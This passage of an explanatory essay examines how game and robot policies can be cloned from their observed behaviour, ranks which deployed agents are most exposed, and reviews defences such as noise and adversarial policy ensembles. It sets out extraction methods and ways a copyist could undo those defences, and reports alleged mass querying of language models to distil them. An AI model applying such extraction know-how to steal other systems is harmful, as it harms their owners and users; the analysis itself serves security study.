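If the code could be of any size, the inverse model would copy the whole next frame into it. Schmidt and Jiang therefore make it build each code from a limited set of parts. The forward model already has the earlier frame, so the most efficient code records only the change, and in a predictable game the change depends mostly on the action. In the courtyard, the networks might use code 7 whenever the robot moves one cell to the right. They have no label identifying this move as "east", but a copyist can still clone a policy that produces code 7 at the depot.

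The policy needs a translation from codes to real actions before it can control anything. Schmidt and Jiang tested this on 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. For each game, they used about 8 million frames from an expert agent trained by reinforcement learning. With fewer than 256 labelled steps for learning the translation, the policy matched an agent trained from scratch for 4 million steps. When the policy could also play the game and receive its rewards, it reached the expert's level within 4 million frames, while an agent without the footage reached 44% of that level.

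The codes describe visible effects, which causes trouble when an effect is delayed or something else moves. If a button launches a rocket a second later, the copy learns to press it when the rocket launches. Random events take up room in the code, leaving less for the action. When the picture scrolls, the code also has to describe scenery coming into view, and the same button may get different codes in different places. These problems may explain why extra labelled steps stopped helping before the copies matched those that practised in the game.

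Robotics researchers have since adopted the method. *PlaySlot* (2025) learns a policy that outputs codes from unlabelled expert video, and uses a small labelled set to learn how to turn the codes into robot commands. *ELA* (2026) uses video of both people and robots. Each code covers several frames, and a decoder turns it into a sequence of continuous commands.

### One agent instead of a crowd

The Minecraft and NitroGen policies learned from many people, so they may not play like any one of them. Copying one agent requires footage of that agent. Getting enough needn't be a problem, since one agent streaming around the clock produces 240 hours in ten days. The Minecraft clone started making crafting tables only when it had more than 5,000 hours of training video. One agent would need about seven months to produce that much, and 30 instances of it running at once would need a week. A single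 agent is also more consistent than a large group of people, which should reduce the amount of footage needed, but its matches may then show less of how it recovers from bad situations.

Torabi and colleagues, and Schmidt and Jiang, copied individual agents in the laboratory, from exact states or clean simulator frames. Baker and colleagues, and Magne and colleagues, used messy public video, but it showed people. None of the four studies reproduced a particular deployed agent from public footage. That would be a natural next experiment, and for a game with plenty of footage, these studies have already carried out every step separately, as far as I can see.

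All four studies scored performance and didn't check fidelity, meaning whether a copy made the same choices as the original. Schmidt and Jiang's policies scored higher than the expert in 9 of the 16 games, so practice had evidently changed their behaviour. Cleaning the training data can also change a copy's behaviour. If an agent wins by waiting for its opponent to make a mistake, a copy trained with NitroGen's filter for idle play would lack much of that habit. Measuring fidelity would require comparing the copy's actions directly with the original's, as Chen and colleagues did on Cart-Pole.

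### Robots that learn from film

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a robot policy built on a network that generates video. DreamZero learned from about 500 hours of teleoperation on a two-armed robot to predict the next frames and the matching commands together. Video without commands can still train the part that predicts frames.

The researchers picked nine tasks that were not in the robot's training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, and recorded eight demonstrations of each. One set of videos showed a different two-armed robot, and the other showed people, filmed from their own viewpoint.

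| Extra film | Average task progress | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 7.6 |
| 12 minutes of people | 54.3% | 10.4 |
| 20 minutes of another robot | 55.4% | 9.5 |

These are large gains for so little video, but the measurements are noisy. If the errors are independent, the 17.1-point gain from the other robot's video has a standard error of about 12, so chance could account for a good part of it. The progress score also gives credit for unfinished tasks. In a separate test on a single-armed robot, without extra video, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed the task in only 22.5% of its attempts.

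The film added to what the robot had already learned from hundreds of hours of labelled data. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that human video could nearly double performance in situations that only the human data covered, but only after the policy had trained on a sufficiently wide range of robot data. In *Zero-WAM* (2026), a video of a person doing a task serves as the instruction, and the robot attempts the task without further training. This worked for unseen tasks in simulation and for new arrangements of tasks on a real robot.

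Someone copying an agent may not have to build the underlying model, since developers publish some of these models, including a version of DreamZero. But in the DreamZero experiment, people demonstrated chosen tasks for the camera in a laboratory. DreamZero's developers leave learning from everyday video to future work, and a passer-by's video of a working robot would be even harder to use.

### Forces and touch

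The unknown timing, physics and noise that Amir and colleagues describe make it hard to infer commands from a moving robot. When a robot holds something still, even a perfect camera can't reveal the force. Suppose a gripper with two jaws holds a wine glass that weighs 0.3 kilograms, with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Each jaw must press with at least

0.3 × 9.8 / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 3 newtons

or the glass slips. If it breaks at 20 newtons, every force between 3 and 20 gives the same picture. The same goes for the torques in an arm that is wiping a table, which depend on how hard it presses.

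Many policies avoid part of this problem because they don't command torques. DreamZero outputs changes in joint position and leaves the forces to the robot's controller, so a copyist could try to read the positions from film. This works for a wave of the arm but not for a grip. To squeeze a glass 60 millimetres wide, a policy typically commands a position-controlled gripper to close to a smaller gap, say 50 millimetres, but the glass stops it at 60, which is the width the film shows. A clone that commands 60 will touch the glass without squeezing it and drop it when the arm lifts. Practice on a similar gripper would train the copyist's inverse model to command a smaller gap than the film shows, which may be enough for a working copy but wouldn't recover how hard the original squeezed.

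Touch, like battery level, is an input that video doesn't record. A robot with fingertip sensors may tighten its grip when they detect a glass starting to slip. Someone watching the video sees the fingers tighten, but often not the tiny slip that caused it.

### Different bodies

A person folds a shirt with ten fingers, while the robot learning from the video may have two grippers with two jaws each. Some methods convert the hand's path into a path for the gripper, and others edit the video to replace the person with a robot. *Co-World Model for Human-Video-to-Robot Transfer via Co-Constructed Shared Latent Dynamics* (2026) argues that such methods transfer shapes, goals and progress without modelling how an action changes the task, so they bypass the difference between bodies instead of resolving it. The paper is proposing an alternative, but the gap it identifies is real. A gripper can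 follow a thumb's path exactly and still fail to turn a key, because the thumb was pushing against a finger that the gripper doesn't have.

The DreamZero results don't establish how much the difference lowers performance. Its developers suggest that film of the other robot helped more because both robots have two arms and simple grippers. But the gap between the two kinds of film was only 1.1 points, far less than the measurement error, and there was more film of the robot.

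A copyist who buys the same model of robot doesn't have to translate its movements to a different body, and can practise on it to train an inverse model that fits the original. Even a different robot may need little practice. DreamZero's developers adapted their policy to a new two-armed robot with 30 minutes of data, and it could then follow instructions involving objects that weren't in that data, although they give no success rate for this test. Copying is harder when the original has an unusual hand or a custom body and its maker doesn't sell it, because the copyist then has to translate its movements to another machine.

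## Which games and robots are most exposed

Someone who copies an agent needs records of what it did and a reason to want the copy. Records of the famous game agents are available, but there is little reason to copy them. For example, anyone can download games that AlphaGo played, but strong Go programs are free. With robots, there is often a reason to make a copy but few records to make it from.

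### What decides exposure

Behaviour cloning needs the agent's inputs and its actions, so an agent is more exposed by an exact log of both than by video. More runs help the copyist, especially if the copyist can start them. A freely available simulator also helps, because the copy can practise in it, as GAIL requires. The copyist needs more data when there are more distinct situations that matter. The delivery robot has 15 free cells to deal with, while a car in traffic meets a slightly different scene every second.

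Those conditions decide whether copying would work. Whether anyone would bother is a question of money. Copying makes sense only if

cost of copying < value of the copy, and

cost of copying < cost of the cheapest other way to get the same skill.

Copying a perfect noughts-and-crosses program fails the second test, because a student can write one in an afternoon. The test doesn't apply to someone who wants the original's particular way of playing, because no other program plays that way.

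### Go, chess and shogi

A few lines of text record a board game completely. In 2017, DeepMind withdrew its Go program AlphaGo from competition and published 50 games it had played against itself (Hassabis and Silver, *AlphaGo's next move*, 2017). AlphaGo made every move, so at roughly 200 moves a game, they contain about 10,000 of its decisions. Its successor, AlphaZero, also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and Silver, Hubert and colleagues offered 210 of its chess games and 100 of its shogi games for download (*AlphaZero*, 2018). Their reported results covered 1,000 chess games, as ChessBase noted in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, so most of the match record stayed private.

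These logs are small. The AlphaZero training run for Go that Silver and colleagues plot lasted about 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions. AlphaGo's 50 games contain about one position for every 290,000 in that run. The gap is enormous, though the comparison is a little unfair to an imitator, which would see good moves from the start, while AlphaZero began with random play.

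AlphaZero's moves also depend on a search through possible continuations, guided by its network. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, or some 3.6 million for a move that took a minute. A clone trained on the recorded moves would have to reach the same choices without searching, unless its builder added a search.

People may have learned more from AlphaGo's games than a clone would have. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, opened a match against AlphaGo with a corner move that professionals rarely played but AlphaGo often did. A person can adopt one idea from a handful of games because they already know how to play the rest of the game.

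Training a board-game agent through self-play is a better way to get a strong player than copying an existing one. Hassabis and Silver hoped other developers would use DeepMind's published methods to build strong Go programs, and several did. Leela Zero and KataGo for Go, and Leela Chess Zero for chess, all learned largely by playing themselves, and all are free. AlphaZero's training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, although on far more hardware than most people have. The remaining reason to copy a board-game agent is to look for blind spots in a private one, like the weakness researchers found in KataGo.

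### Poker

Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built in 2019, beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They published the 10,000 hands from its main experiment, including every player's private cards. The private cards are important because someone watching an ordinary poker game can't see which cards a player folded.

Even with the cards visible, 10,000 hands give a copyist few examples of each decision. Hold'em has 169 different kinds of starting hand, and the right play depends on the seat. Pluribus was first to act in about a sixth of the hands, so there are only about 10 examples of each kind of starting hand in that seat. Good poker requires random choices, so the copyist has to estimate how often Pluribus makes each one. If Pluribus raised with a certain hand 7 times out of 10, its true frequency could plausibly be anything from 35% to 93%. Estimating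 it to within 5 percentage points could take nearly 400 examples. A network can reduce the number needed by sharing information between similar hands, but this is the simplest decision in the game, and later rounds have vastly more situations.

Brown and Sandholm did not release the program, partly out of concern for online poker. Even so, copying it would have been a strange way to get a strong player, because they computed its main strategy in eight days on a single 64-core server. They estimated that renting the computing would cost about $150, not counting their own expertise.

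### How far a chess program's outputs carry

The strongest demonstration that a skill can be copied from outputs comes from legitimate research using Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in the positions for 50 milliseconds each. This produced about 15 billion evaluations, which would take one processor about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the evaluations.

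The chess network picks the move with the best predicted value and does not search further ahead. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was several hundred points lower, so it had not learned everything that Stockfish finds by searching.

Someone copying a private program from downloaded matches would have much less information to work with than Ruoss and colleagues did. The matches show only the move played in each position, not the values of the moves the program rejected, and there are hundreds or thousands of games instead of millions. But a website that lets visitors analyse any position with a private engine, and shows a score for each move, would give copyists the same kind of data Ruoss and colleagues used.

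### StarCraft and Dota

In 2019, two agents played large numbers of ordinary people. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game *StarCraft II* under anonymous accounts on the official European ladder and finished above 99.8% of ranked players. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team in the battle game *Dota 2*. OpenAI opened it to the public for a few days in April, and it won all but 42 of 7,257 competitive games.

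Matches in these games are unusually well recorded. A *StarCraft II* replay file stores both players' commands, from which the game can rebuild every moment of the match. DeepMind published AlphaStar's replays, so a copyist can get the agent's exact actions. The software for running agents in the game is free, so the copy can also practise there.

Anyone trying to copy AlphaStar would have too few of its games to learn from. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar by imitation on about 971,000 replays of human matches, and that stage alone put it above roughly 84% of players. AlphaStar's public games number in the hundreds. A clone that already plays well might pick up some of AlphaStar's habits from them, but it couldn't learn the game from so few examples.

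OpenAI Five looks like a better target for copying. It chose about 7.5 actions a second for each of five heroes, which comes to about 67,500 decisions in a half-hour match and about 490 million across its 7,257 public games. No other public exhibition of a game agent seems to have produced so much behaviour in so short a time. Training the agent, by contrast, took about ten months.

Neither agent would be very useful to copy today, though. Both are no longer available to play, so no one can start new matches, and the publishers have since changed the rules and units of both games many times. OpenAI Five could also play only 17 of more than a hundred heroes. A comparable agent that a publisher kept online permanently would be easier to copy, because the log of its matches would keep growing and would include matches from the current version of the game.

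### Agents inside games on sale

Anyone who owns *Gran Turismo 7* can race against Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing agent trained by reinforcement learning, as often as they like. Sophy became a permanent opponent in the game in late 2023, and version 3.0 arrived in a paid add-on in December 2025. In Sony's original experiments, Sophy set its steering and pedal positions ten times a second. At that rate, 100 ten-minute races would contain 600,000 decisions for each car.

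A player can see how the agent's car moves but not the commands it receives. By recording their own controller inputs alongside the screen, the player can collect labelled examples of how steering and braking affect a car in the game. Those examples are enough to train an inverse dynamics model to infer many of the agent's commands from video, as in the Minecraft experiment. Letting the copy practise is harder, because the game runs on a console in real time and the player can't connect training software to it directly the way Sony's researchers could.

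The clone would have limited uses because it would be fitted to the physics of *Gran Turismo 7*, and another studio's game has different physics. But a player could still use it to cheat and win online races.

In the best-known case of that kind of cheating, players used the original bot rather than a clone. Nexto is a bot for the car-football game *Rocket League*, made by hobbyists who shared its files so that people could play against it offline. Around the start of 2023, cheaters connected it to ranked online matches and let it play for them. It played at full strength, and they didn't have to record matches or train anything. Nexto is evidence that some players want a strong agent badly enough to cheat with one, but it doesn't show that they would go to the trouble of cloning one and accept whatever skill the clone lost.

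### Robots that their buyers can log

Someone who buys a robot may get better records than any spectator. The Chinese maker Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and the developer version of its G1 gives programmers access to the joint sensors and motors. If the owner can also read the built-in controller's commands, and the controller acts 50 times a second, the owner can record 180,000 pairs of states and actions an hour. The owner can also push the robot, trip it or put it on ice to see how it recovers from situations that don't occur in clean runs.

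Copying hardly matters for walking, because developers can train a walking controller in simulation in hours. Skills with hands and objects still take thousands of hours of demonstrations. The American-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid whose remote operators can take over chores that it can't yet do alone. A policy that folds laundry in many different homes would be well worth copying if the robot's buyer could access the images and commands inside it.

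How much a buyer can access depends on the product, and outsiders sometimes gain access too. Gong and colleagues describe internet scans that found robots running ROS, a widely used framework for passing messages between a robot's parts, without any authentication. Strangers could list the robot's sensors and motors, subscribe to its data streams and even send it commands. They also cover tests in which telemetry and cloud connections on deployed robots exposed sensitive information about the robot's state. The researchers were worried about spying and sabotage, but a stream that carries both camera images and motor commands can also be used as training data for behaviour cloning.

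A cloned household robot could expose its users as well as its maker. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which anyone who could run a policy adapted to one person could infer that person's preferences from the robot's actions. A faithful clone would presumably reveal the same preferences, such as where a family keeps its medicine.

### Policies sold as a service

Many customers will never own the policy that runs their robots. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* describes two arrangements. The provider either hosts the policy and receives observations from the customer's robot over a network, or delivers a sealed package that runs on the customer's site. Both give the customer query access, the strongest of the four levels of access, because the customer can submit an observation and read the resulting action.

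Watching a robot may not reveal all of its model's output, but this does little to hinder copying. A model can produce 32 numbers per step, of which a single-arm robot executes only 7 and a two-armed robot 14. The unused numbers don't move anything, so a clone doesn't need them.

A customer who clones a production policy gains the provider's private work. According to the paper, these policies are usually private versions of a base model that the provider has adapted with its own demonstrations and the customer's task data, and they may be larger than anything released for research. The economic argument for cloning is strongest for these policies.

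### Is copying a large robot policy worth it?

Amir and colleagues argue that copying a policy often isn't worthwhile for a thief. They were responding to the objection that a thief could remove their watermark by training a copy. Large robot and driving policies learn from vast and varied private data, some of it from different robots and from simulators. A thief with one or a few robots may not be able to collect enough behaviour to match that, and a provider can limit or charge for queries. Copies are also imperfect, so they are worth less than the original.

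The first reason is convincing if the goal is to copy everything a large policy can do. A year of recordings from one packing station won't reproduce a policy that learned from 10,000 hours of demonstrations in hundreds of settings. But the customer at the packing station may only want a copy that can pack, and the log of a single shift may be enough to train one.

The second reason has less evidence behind it. Amir and colleagues did not measure any copies of large robot policies, and the study they cite for the loss of performance trained small image classifiers to imitate bigger ones. Some loss is likely, but a packing robot that drops one parcel in 200 instead of one in 300 may still be worth having, depending on the supplier's monthly fee.

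Two watermarking papers from 2026 treat unauthorised reuse of robot policies as a real threat, but neither focuses on cloning. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* assumes a thief who already has the model's files. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* assumes one who resells access to the original service under another name, and it puts cloning outside its main threat because a clone takes the usual data and computation to train and loses some ability. Both are therefore mostly consistent with the paper discussed above, which also holds that a thief would prefer the original to a copy.

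Each paper that calls cloning costly also proposes a watermark, which would be less useful if cloning were cheap, because cloning is one of the surest ways to remove a watermark. None of the papers estimates the cost.

A side experiment in the paper on reselling comes closer than any other published test to extracting a vision-language-action model. The researchers took recorded demonstrations of ten simulated household tasks, kept the images, and replaced the recorded actions with those of π0.5, an open model from Physical Intelligence. They then trained a student model on the result for 1,500 steps, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They were testing whether the watermark would pass to the student, which it didn't, so they had no reason to make the copy as good as possible.

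Labelling stored images by querying the original is cheap because no robot has to move. At a hypothetical price of one cent per query, labelling 100 hours of images at one query a second would cost $3,600. Letting the original drive a real robot for 100 hours would tie up the robot just as human demonstrations would, and would only remove the need for a human operator.

The experiment is less alarming than it sounds because the recorded demonstrations already included good actions, so a copyist who had them could have trained on those without using the original. Relabelling is useful when the copyist has plenty of relevant images but no actions, for example from cameras on robots doing other jobs. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the cost of such a copy with the cost of learning the same skill from fresh demonstrations. Until then, it is reasonable to think that copying a whole general-purpose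 policy is rarely worthwhile, though copying one narrow skill sometimes is.

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* claims that many companies keep their models closed because they lack a workable way to protect them. If so, they have solved only part of the problem, because keeping the files private doesn't stop a paying customer from cloning a model from its behavior.

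### Networked industrial controllers

The policies inside industrial machines are often tiny by comparison. *Stealthy Imitation* notes that engineers have used reinforcement learning to control cooling systems, the throttle valve of a combustion engine and a small wheeled robot from the automation company Festo. These policies take in a few sensor readings and output a few numbers, so someone copying them has fewer situations to cover than in a kitchen.

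Watching such a controller can be slow. One that adjusts a cooling system every five minutes produces only 288 actions a day, and most days bring similar conditions. Sending it made-up readings over a network is faster, and avoids the risk of damaging equipment or attracting attention by pushing the real plant into odd states. The attack in *Stealthy Imitation* is designed for this situation. The paper adds that if an owner retrains the controller for the same working conditions, the attacker's estimate of its normal inputs still holds, so copying the new version takes fewer queries. This should worry owners who rely on frequent updates.

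The value of the copy is more doubtful, since a cooling policy tuned to one building is of little use in another. A copy would help a saboteur look for weaknesses, and the estimated inputs might help a competitor guess which sensors the owner uses. *Stealthy Imitation* says the conditions for its attack are common because so many control systems are now networked, but it cites no incident. A network connection doesn't necessarily let strangers write to the policy's inputs, and if it does, that access is a worse problem for the owner than copying.

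### Robotaxis and warehouse arms

Driverless taxis work as publicly as any robot. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 2,500 of them by late 2025. Pedestrians can film them, rival cars with cameras record them all day, and a passenger can film both the road ahead and the screen that shows nearby cars and people. Driving policies are also among the most valuable policies, and after years of work there is still no cheap way to make one.

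Film of a self-driving car is poor training data for copying it because it leaves out the car's laser and radar measurements, detailed map and planned route. A car that slows down for no visible reason may have detected a cyclist who doesn't appear in the film. Film does capture ordinary driving well, but a competitor has the least need to copy that, since it can film human drivers on the same streets.

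A good robotaxi stands out by how it handles rare events, which an observer seldom sees. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in 10,000 miles, and a bystander's camera follows each passing robotaxi for a tenth of a mile. On average, the bystander would have to film 100,000 passes to catch the situation once. A competitor with a fleet of camera cars could catch it sooner, but those cars would also encounter dangerous situations themselves and record them with complete sensor data.

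Warehouse robots are among the least exposed. Amazon announced its millionth robot in 2025, and nearly all of them work where the public can't see them. The same year, it introduced Vulcan, a robot that picks and stows goods with the help of touch sensors. A video of Vulcan wouldn't capture the sensor readings.

Walls don't block every signal from a robot. Gong and colleagues cover experiments in which a smartphone near a robot picked up enough sound to identify its movements and reconstruct its workflow, and others that did something similar from the timing and size of encrypted network messages. An eavesdropper might learn that an arm is packing, and how fast. That is commercially useful, but it includes neither the images the policy received nor the exact commands it gave. The main risk to a robot behind walls comes from people inside. Amazon runs its own robots, so those people are its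 employees, while a supplier whose robots work in a customer's warehouse also has to consider the customer.

### The ranking

The ranking below is based on both how easy each agent is to copy and how strong the incentive is to copy it, given how people use these agents in 2026. The order is a matter of judgement, and neighbouring rows could reasonably swap places. The ranking excludes Nexto and Stockfish because anyone can download them.

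| Rank | Agent | What makes it easy or hard to copy | Why copy it, or why not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot policy sold as a service | Customer can query it and read exact actions; limits and fees slow this down | One narrow skill may replace a recurring fee |
| 2 | Home or humanoid robot whose buyer can log it | Long, exact logs, and the buyer can stage unusual situations | Hand skills are expensive to develop; walking is cheap to train afresh |
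| 3 | Racing agent in a game on sale | Unlimited races; player must infer its commands | Useful for cheating, hardly usable in other games |
| 4 | Networked industrial controller | Few inputs; easy only if strangers can reach them | Helps sabotage more than competition |
| 5 | Robotaxi | Constantly on view, but film omits key inputs and rare events | Very valuable, with no cheap alternative |
| 6 | StarCraft and Dota agents | Excellent replays and free practice, but no new matches | Retired, and the games have changed |
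| 7 | Board-game and poker agents | Exact but short records | Free programs or cheap training give the same skill |
| 8 | Warehouse arm behind walls | Outsiders get sound and network traffic at most | Valuable, but only insiders can log it |

In the top two rows, a paying customer is the most likely to copy the system, far more so than a stranger with a camera.

### Documented cases

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of anyone stealing a robot or game policy by observation. The security literature on robots barely considers it. Gong and colleagues sorted 96 papers into groups of attacks, from poisoned training data to hijacked communications, and none of the groups is for copying a policy from its behaviour. A survey of research papers might not pick up a theft, though, because a company that cloned a supplier's packing policy would have no reason to announce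 it, and the supplier might never find out.

The known disputes over robot technology are about files. In the most famous one, Waymo accused a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 confidential documents before he started a company that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

The closest documented cases of copying from behaviour involve language models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on them. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models, and OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models. These are accusations by companies that compete with the accused,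 and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a rival model's ability came from them.

Amir and colleagues expect limits on queries to discourage copying, but Anthropic's figures weaken that part of their case. Its 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 each, which a strict limit per account might never catch. Copiers could also spread their queries across many accounts to target a robot policy behind a public interface. Recording physical robots is much slower. A robot that produces one chunk of actions every second for eight hours a day would need about 555 days to produce 16 million chunks.

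## Defences that change what the agent does

An owner can alter a model's outputs so that an observer learns less from them, a defence known as output perturbation. This does very little harm to a classifier's usefulness. If the network computes scores of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the owner can report 0.6 and 0.4. The customer still gets the right answer, but anyone training a copy on the scores gets misleading numbers.

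The delivery robot's owner has no scores to blur, so the owner can mislead an observer only by making the robot drive differently, which delays the parcel.

### Adding noise

Suppose that at each step the owner makes the robot take its usual move (east, east, then north) 70% of the time and go west the other 30%. At the depot, going west runs into the edge of the courtyard and wastes a move. The average delivery now takes 5.8 moves instead of 3, and the average return falls from 7 to 4.2.

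The neighbour can undo this by tallying the recorded moves for each cell and copying the most common one. After 25 visits to a cell, the chance that west has the higher count is about 1.7%. The copy leaves out the noise, so it delivers in 3 moves, earns a return of 7 and outperforms the robot it learned from. A cloned network doesn't need the tally, because it learns probabilities of roughly 0.7 and 0.3, and the copyist sets it to take the more probable move every time. With continuous commands, such as wheel speeds, averaging reduces independent errors. The average of 100 noisy commands has a tenth of the typical error of one.

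Noise can also help the copyist, because random moves push the robot off its usual path and show the neighbour how it gets back.

The owner could add more noise. If the robot takes the usual move 55% of the time, the neighbour needs over 400 visits to each cell to be as sure as before. This delays the copy, but it also cuts the robot's average return almost to 0, which nearly ruins the product.

### How much an observer learns from a run

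Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, asked how an agent can reach its goal while revealing as little as possible about its probabilities. They measure what one observed step reveals by its transition information. If the agent moves from a state to each possible next state q with probability P_q, then

transition information = 1 / Σ P_q(1 − P_q).

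The reciprocal of this number is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate of the probabilities from one observation, so low information means a large error. The information is infinite when the agent always does the same thing, because one observation is enough to learn the probabilities. It is lowest when all the next states are equally likely.

But more randomness isn't always better, because a wandering agent takes more steps and the observer sees them all. Karabag and colleagues therefore add up the information from every observed step of a run. The table applies their formula to the noisy delivery robot, ignoring the 20-move limit on runs.

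| Chance of the usual move | Moves per delivery | Average return | Information per move | Information per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 34 |
| 75% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 13 |
| 55% | 9.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 19 |

Going from 75% to 55% makes the robot worse at its job and gives away more per delivery.

Karabag and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a problem of four states, two of which the observer can see. In the first observed state, the agent can either move to the second or avoid it. Choosing evenly would reveal least about the first state but would send the agent into the second more often, so the best policy moves there with probability 0.38. For larger problems, they use convex optimisation, which standard software solves reliably, to find the best policy that still has a required minimum chance of reaching the goal.

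Their measure rates how precisely an observer can estimate the probabilities, which matters most to an observer who wants to predict the agent, such as a burglar who needs to know where a patrol robot will turn next. Someone copying the delivery robot for its performance needs to know only which move is most common. At 75%, the setting with the least information in the table, a majority vote over 25 visits gets this wrong less than 1% of the time.

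Deceptive reinforcement learning, a related line of research, trains agents to hide where they are going. If the courtyard had a second door at (4,1), the robot's first two moves east from the depot would fit either destination, and an observer could identify the right one only when the robot turned north at (3,1). This may keep a customer's address private for two moves, but it doesn't protect the skill, because the neighbour still records a complete and efficient route to the door.

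### Choosing at random among good actions

Behzadan and Hsu suggested constrained randomisation, which restricts the randomness to actions that lose the agent little reward. It works only for agents that estimate the value of each action. At every step, the agent picks at random among the actions whose estimated value is within a tolerance Ω_max of the best.

Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9.6 and 7, and the tolerance, Ω_max, is 0.5. The second action is 0.4 below the best and the third is 3 below, so the agent chooses evenly between the first two and loses 0.2 on average. The algorithm as printed has the inequality the wrong way round. It adds an action when the gap is at least Ω_max, so this agent would ignore the action worth 9.6 and choose the one worth 7 half the time. The accompanying text makes clear that an action's loss should stay below the maximum.

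That text limits the total loss, but the algorithm checks each step separately. The value of 9.6 is correct only if the agent acts perfectly afterwards, and this agent randomises again at the next step. If all 200 steps of a task offered a similar choice, the average loss would be 40.

A more basic objection is that the rule protects the copyist's return as well as the owner's. The agent only takes actions that are nearly as good as the best one, so a copy that picks any of them will do nearly as well. A copy that matches the agent's action probabilities exactly will earn the same average return. Constrained randomisation can only hinder someone who needs to know the original's next move, such as an opponent preparing for a match.

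Behzadan and Hsu didn't test the idea and presented it as future work. They note that choosing a sensible tolerance would first require a model of how a copy's accuracy grows with the number of observations.

### Adversarial policy ensembles

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train several policies together so that each can do the task but a clone of their combined records can't. They call the policies experts. For each run, the owner draws one expert at random and lets it finish. The log doesn't show which expert was acting, so behaviour cloning learns a blend:

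clone(a|s) = Σ p(expert i | s) × π_i(a|s),

where p(expert i | s) is the share of the records in state s that come from expert i. In effect, the clone redraws the expert at every step.

Training maximises

J = E[return of the ensemble] − β × E[return of the clone],

where β sets how much the owner will sacrifice to hurt the clone. When β is 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. No clone exists during training, so the algorithm simulates one:

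1. Draw an expert, let it complete a run, and record the rewards.
2. Start another run in which the expert changes at every step, according to how often each one has recently appeared in that state.
3. Make actions that earned a high return in the first run more likely, and actions that earned a high return in the second less likely.
4. Repeat with new runs.

Zhan and colleagues tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with the goal in one corner. The agent starts in a random cell, can move in four directions or stay put, and gets −1 per step until it reaches the goal. They trained pairs of experts and cloned each pair from a million recorded steps. For comparison, they cloned ordinary pairs whose training they had stopped early, at about the same return as either the adversarial pairs or those pairs' clones.

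| Pair of policies | Return of the pair | Return of its clone |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Ordinary, stopped at a similar return | −16.74 | −16.67 |
| Ordinary, stopped very early | −44.59 | −44.52 |

The adversarial figures are averages over five training runs, and each of the other two rows is an average over three hand-picked pairs. An optimal policy averages about −9.

In the table, the experts take about 80% more steps than an optimal policy, which for a delivery company would mean nearly twice the driving time per parcel. The paper nevertheless describes this loss as small. It also reports that the clone does over five times worse than an optimal policy. The clone takes 2.7 times as many steps as the experts, which are what the owner actually runs.

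The paper illustrates one pair trained with β = 0.6. The experts average −15.27 and the clone averages −45.18, so J is about 11.8. Two optimal policies with an equally good clone would give a J of −9 + 0.6 × 9, or −3.6, so the objective strongly favours the slower pair.

### Why the clone gets stuck

Blending two good policies can produce a bad one. In the courtyard, eight cells surround the parked van, and one of them is the customer's door. Suppose the robot starts in one of the other seven at random. Policy A always drives clockwise round the van and policy B always drives anticlockwise, and each takes 4 moves on average to reach the door. A copy that tossed a coin in every cell to choose between them would keep turning back and take 12 moves on average.

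But a clone trained on the log doesn't choose between the two policies' moves with equal probability. In the last cell of the clockwise route, seven of every eight recorded moves come from policy A, because A passes through that cell from every starting cell, while policy B moves from it only when it starts there. The clone therefore usually enters the door from that cell. Averaged over all seven starting cells, it takes 4 moves, the same as the owner's pair.

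The same holds for any ensemble if every run reaches the goal and the clone matches the recorded action frequencies in every state. The clone then visits each state as often, on average, as the ensemble did, and earns the same return. The ordinary pairs in the table fit this rule, with gaps of only 0.07.

An ensemble can appear to escape the rule if some runs are very long. Suppose policy A behaves as before unless it starts in the last cell of B's route, where it waits for 1,000 moves on average before entering the door. Policy B does the same in the last cell of A's route. In each of these cells, the log now contains about 1,000 rows of waiting for every 7 rows of entering the door, so the clone also waits there, for about 144 moves on average.

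The pair and the clone both average 146 moves per delivery when every move counts. If the scoring caps each starting cell at 100 moves, the clone averages 100 and the pair averages 17, because the pair waits from only one starting cell in seven.

Zhan and colleagues cap the step counts at 100 in this way. In the pair they illustrate, cells next to the goal have the worst possible score because an expert stays put there. The gap between −16.24 and −44.27 therefore almost certainly depends on very long runs that the scoring cuts short. The defence can still be useful, since an owner might accept a few failed runs to spoil the log. But a copyist could delete long waits from the records before training, as the NitroGen team did with idle play, which would probably undo much of the damage.

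### Copyists with memory

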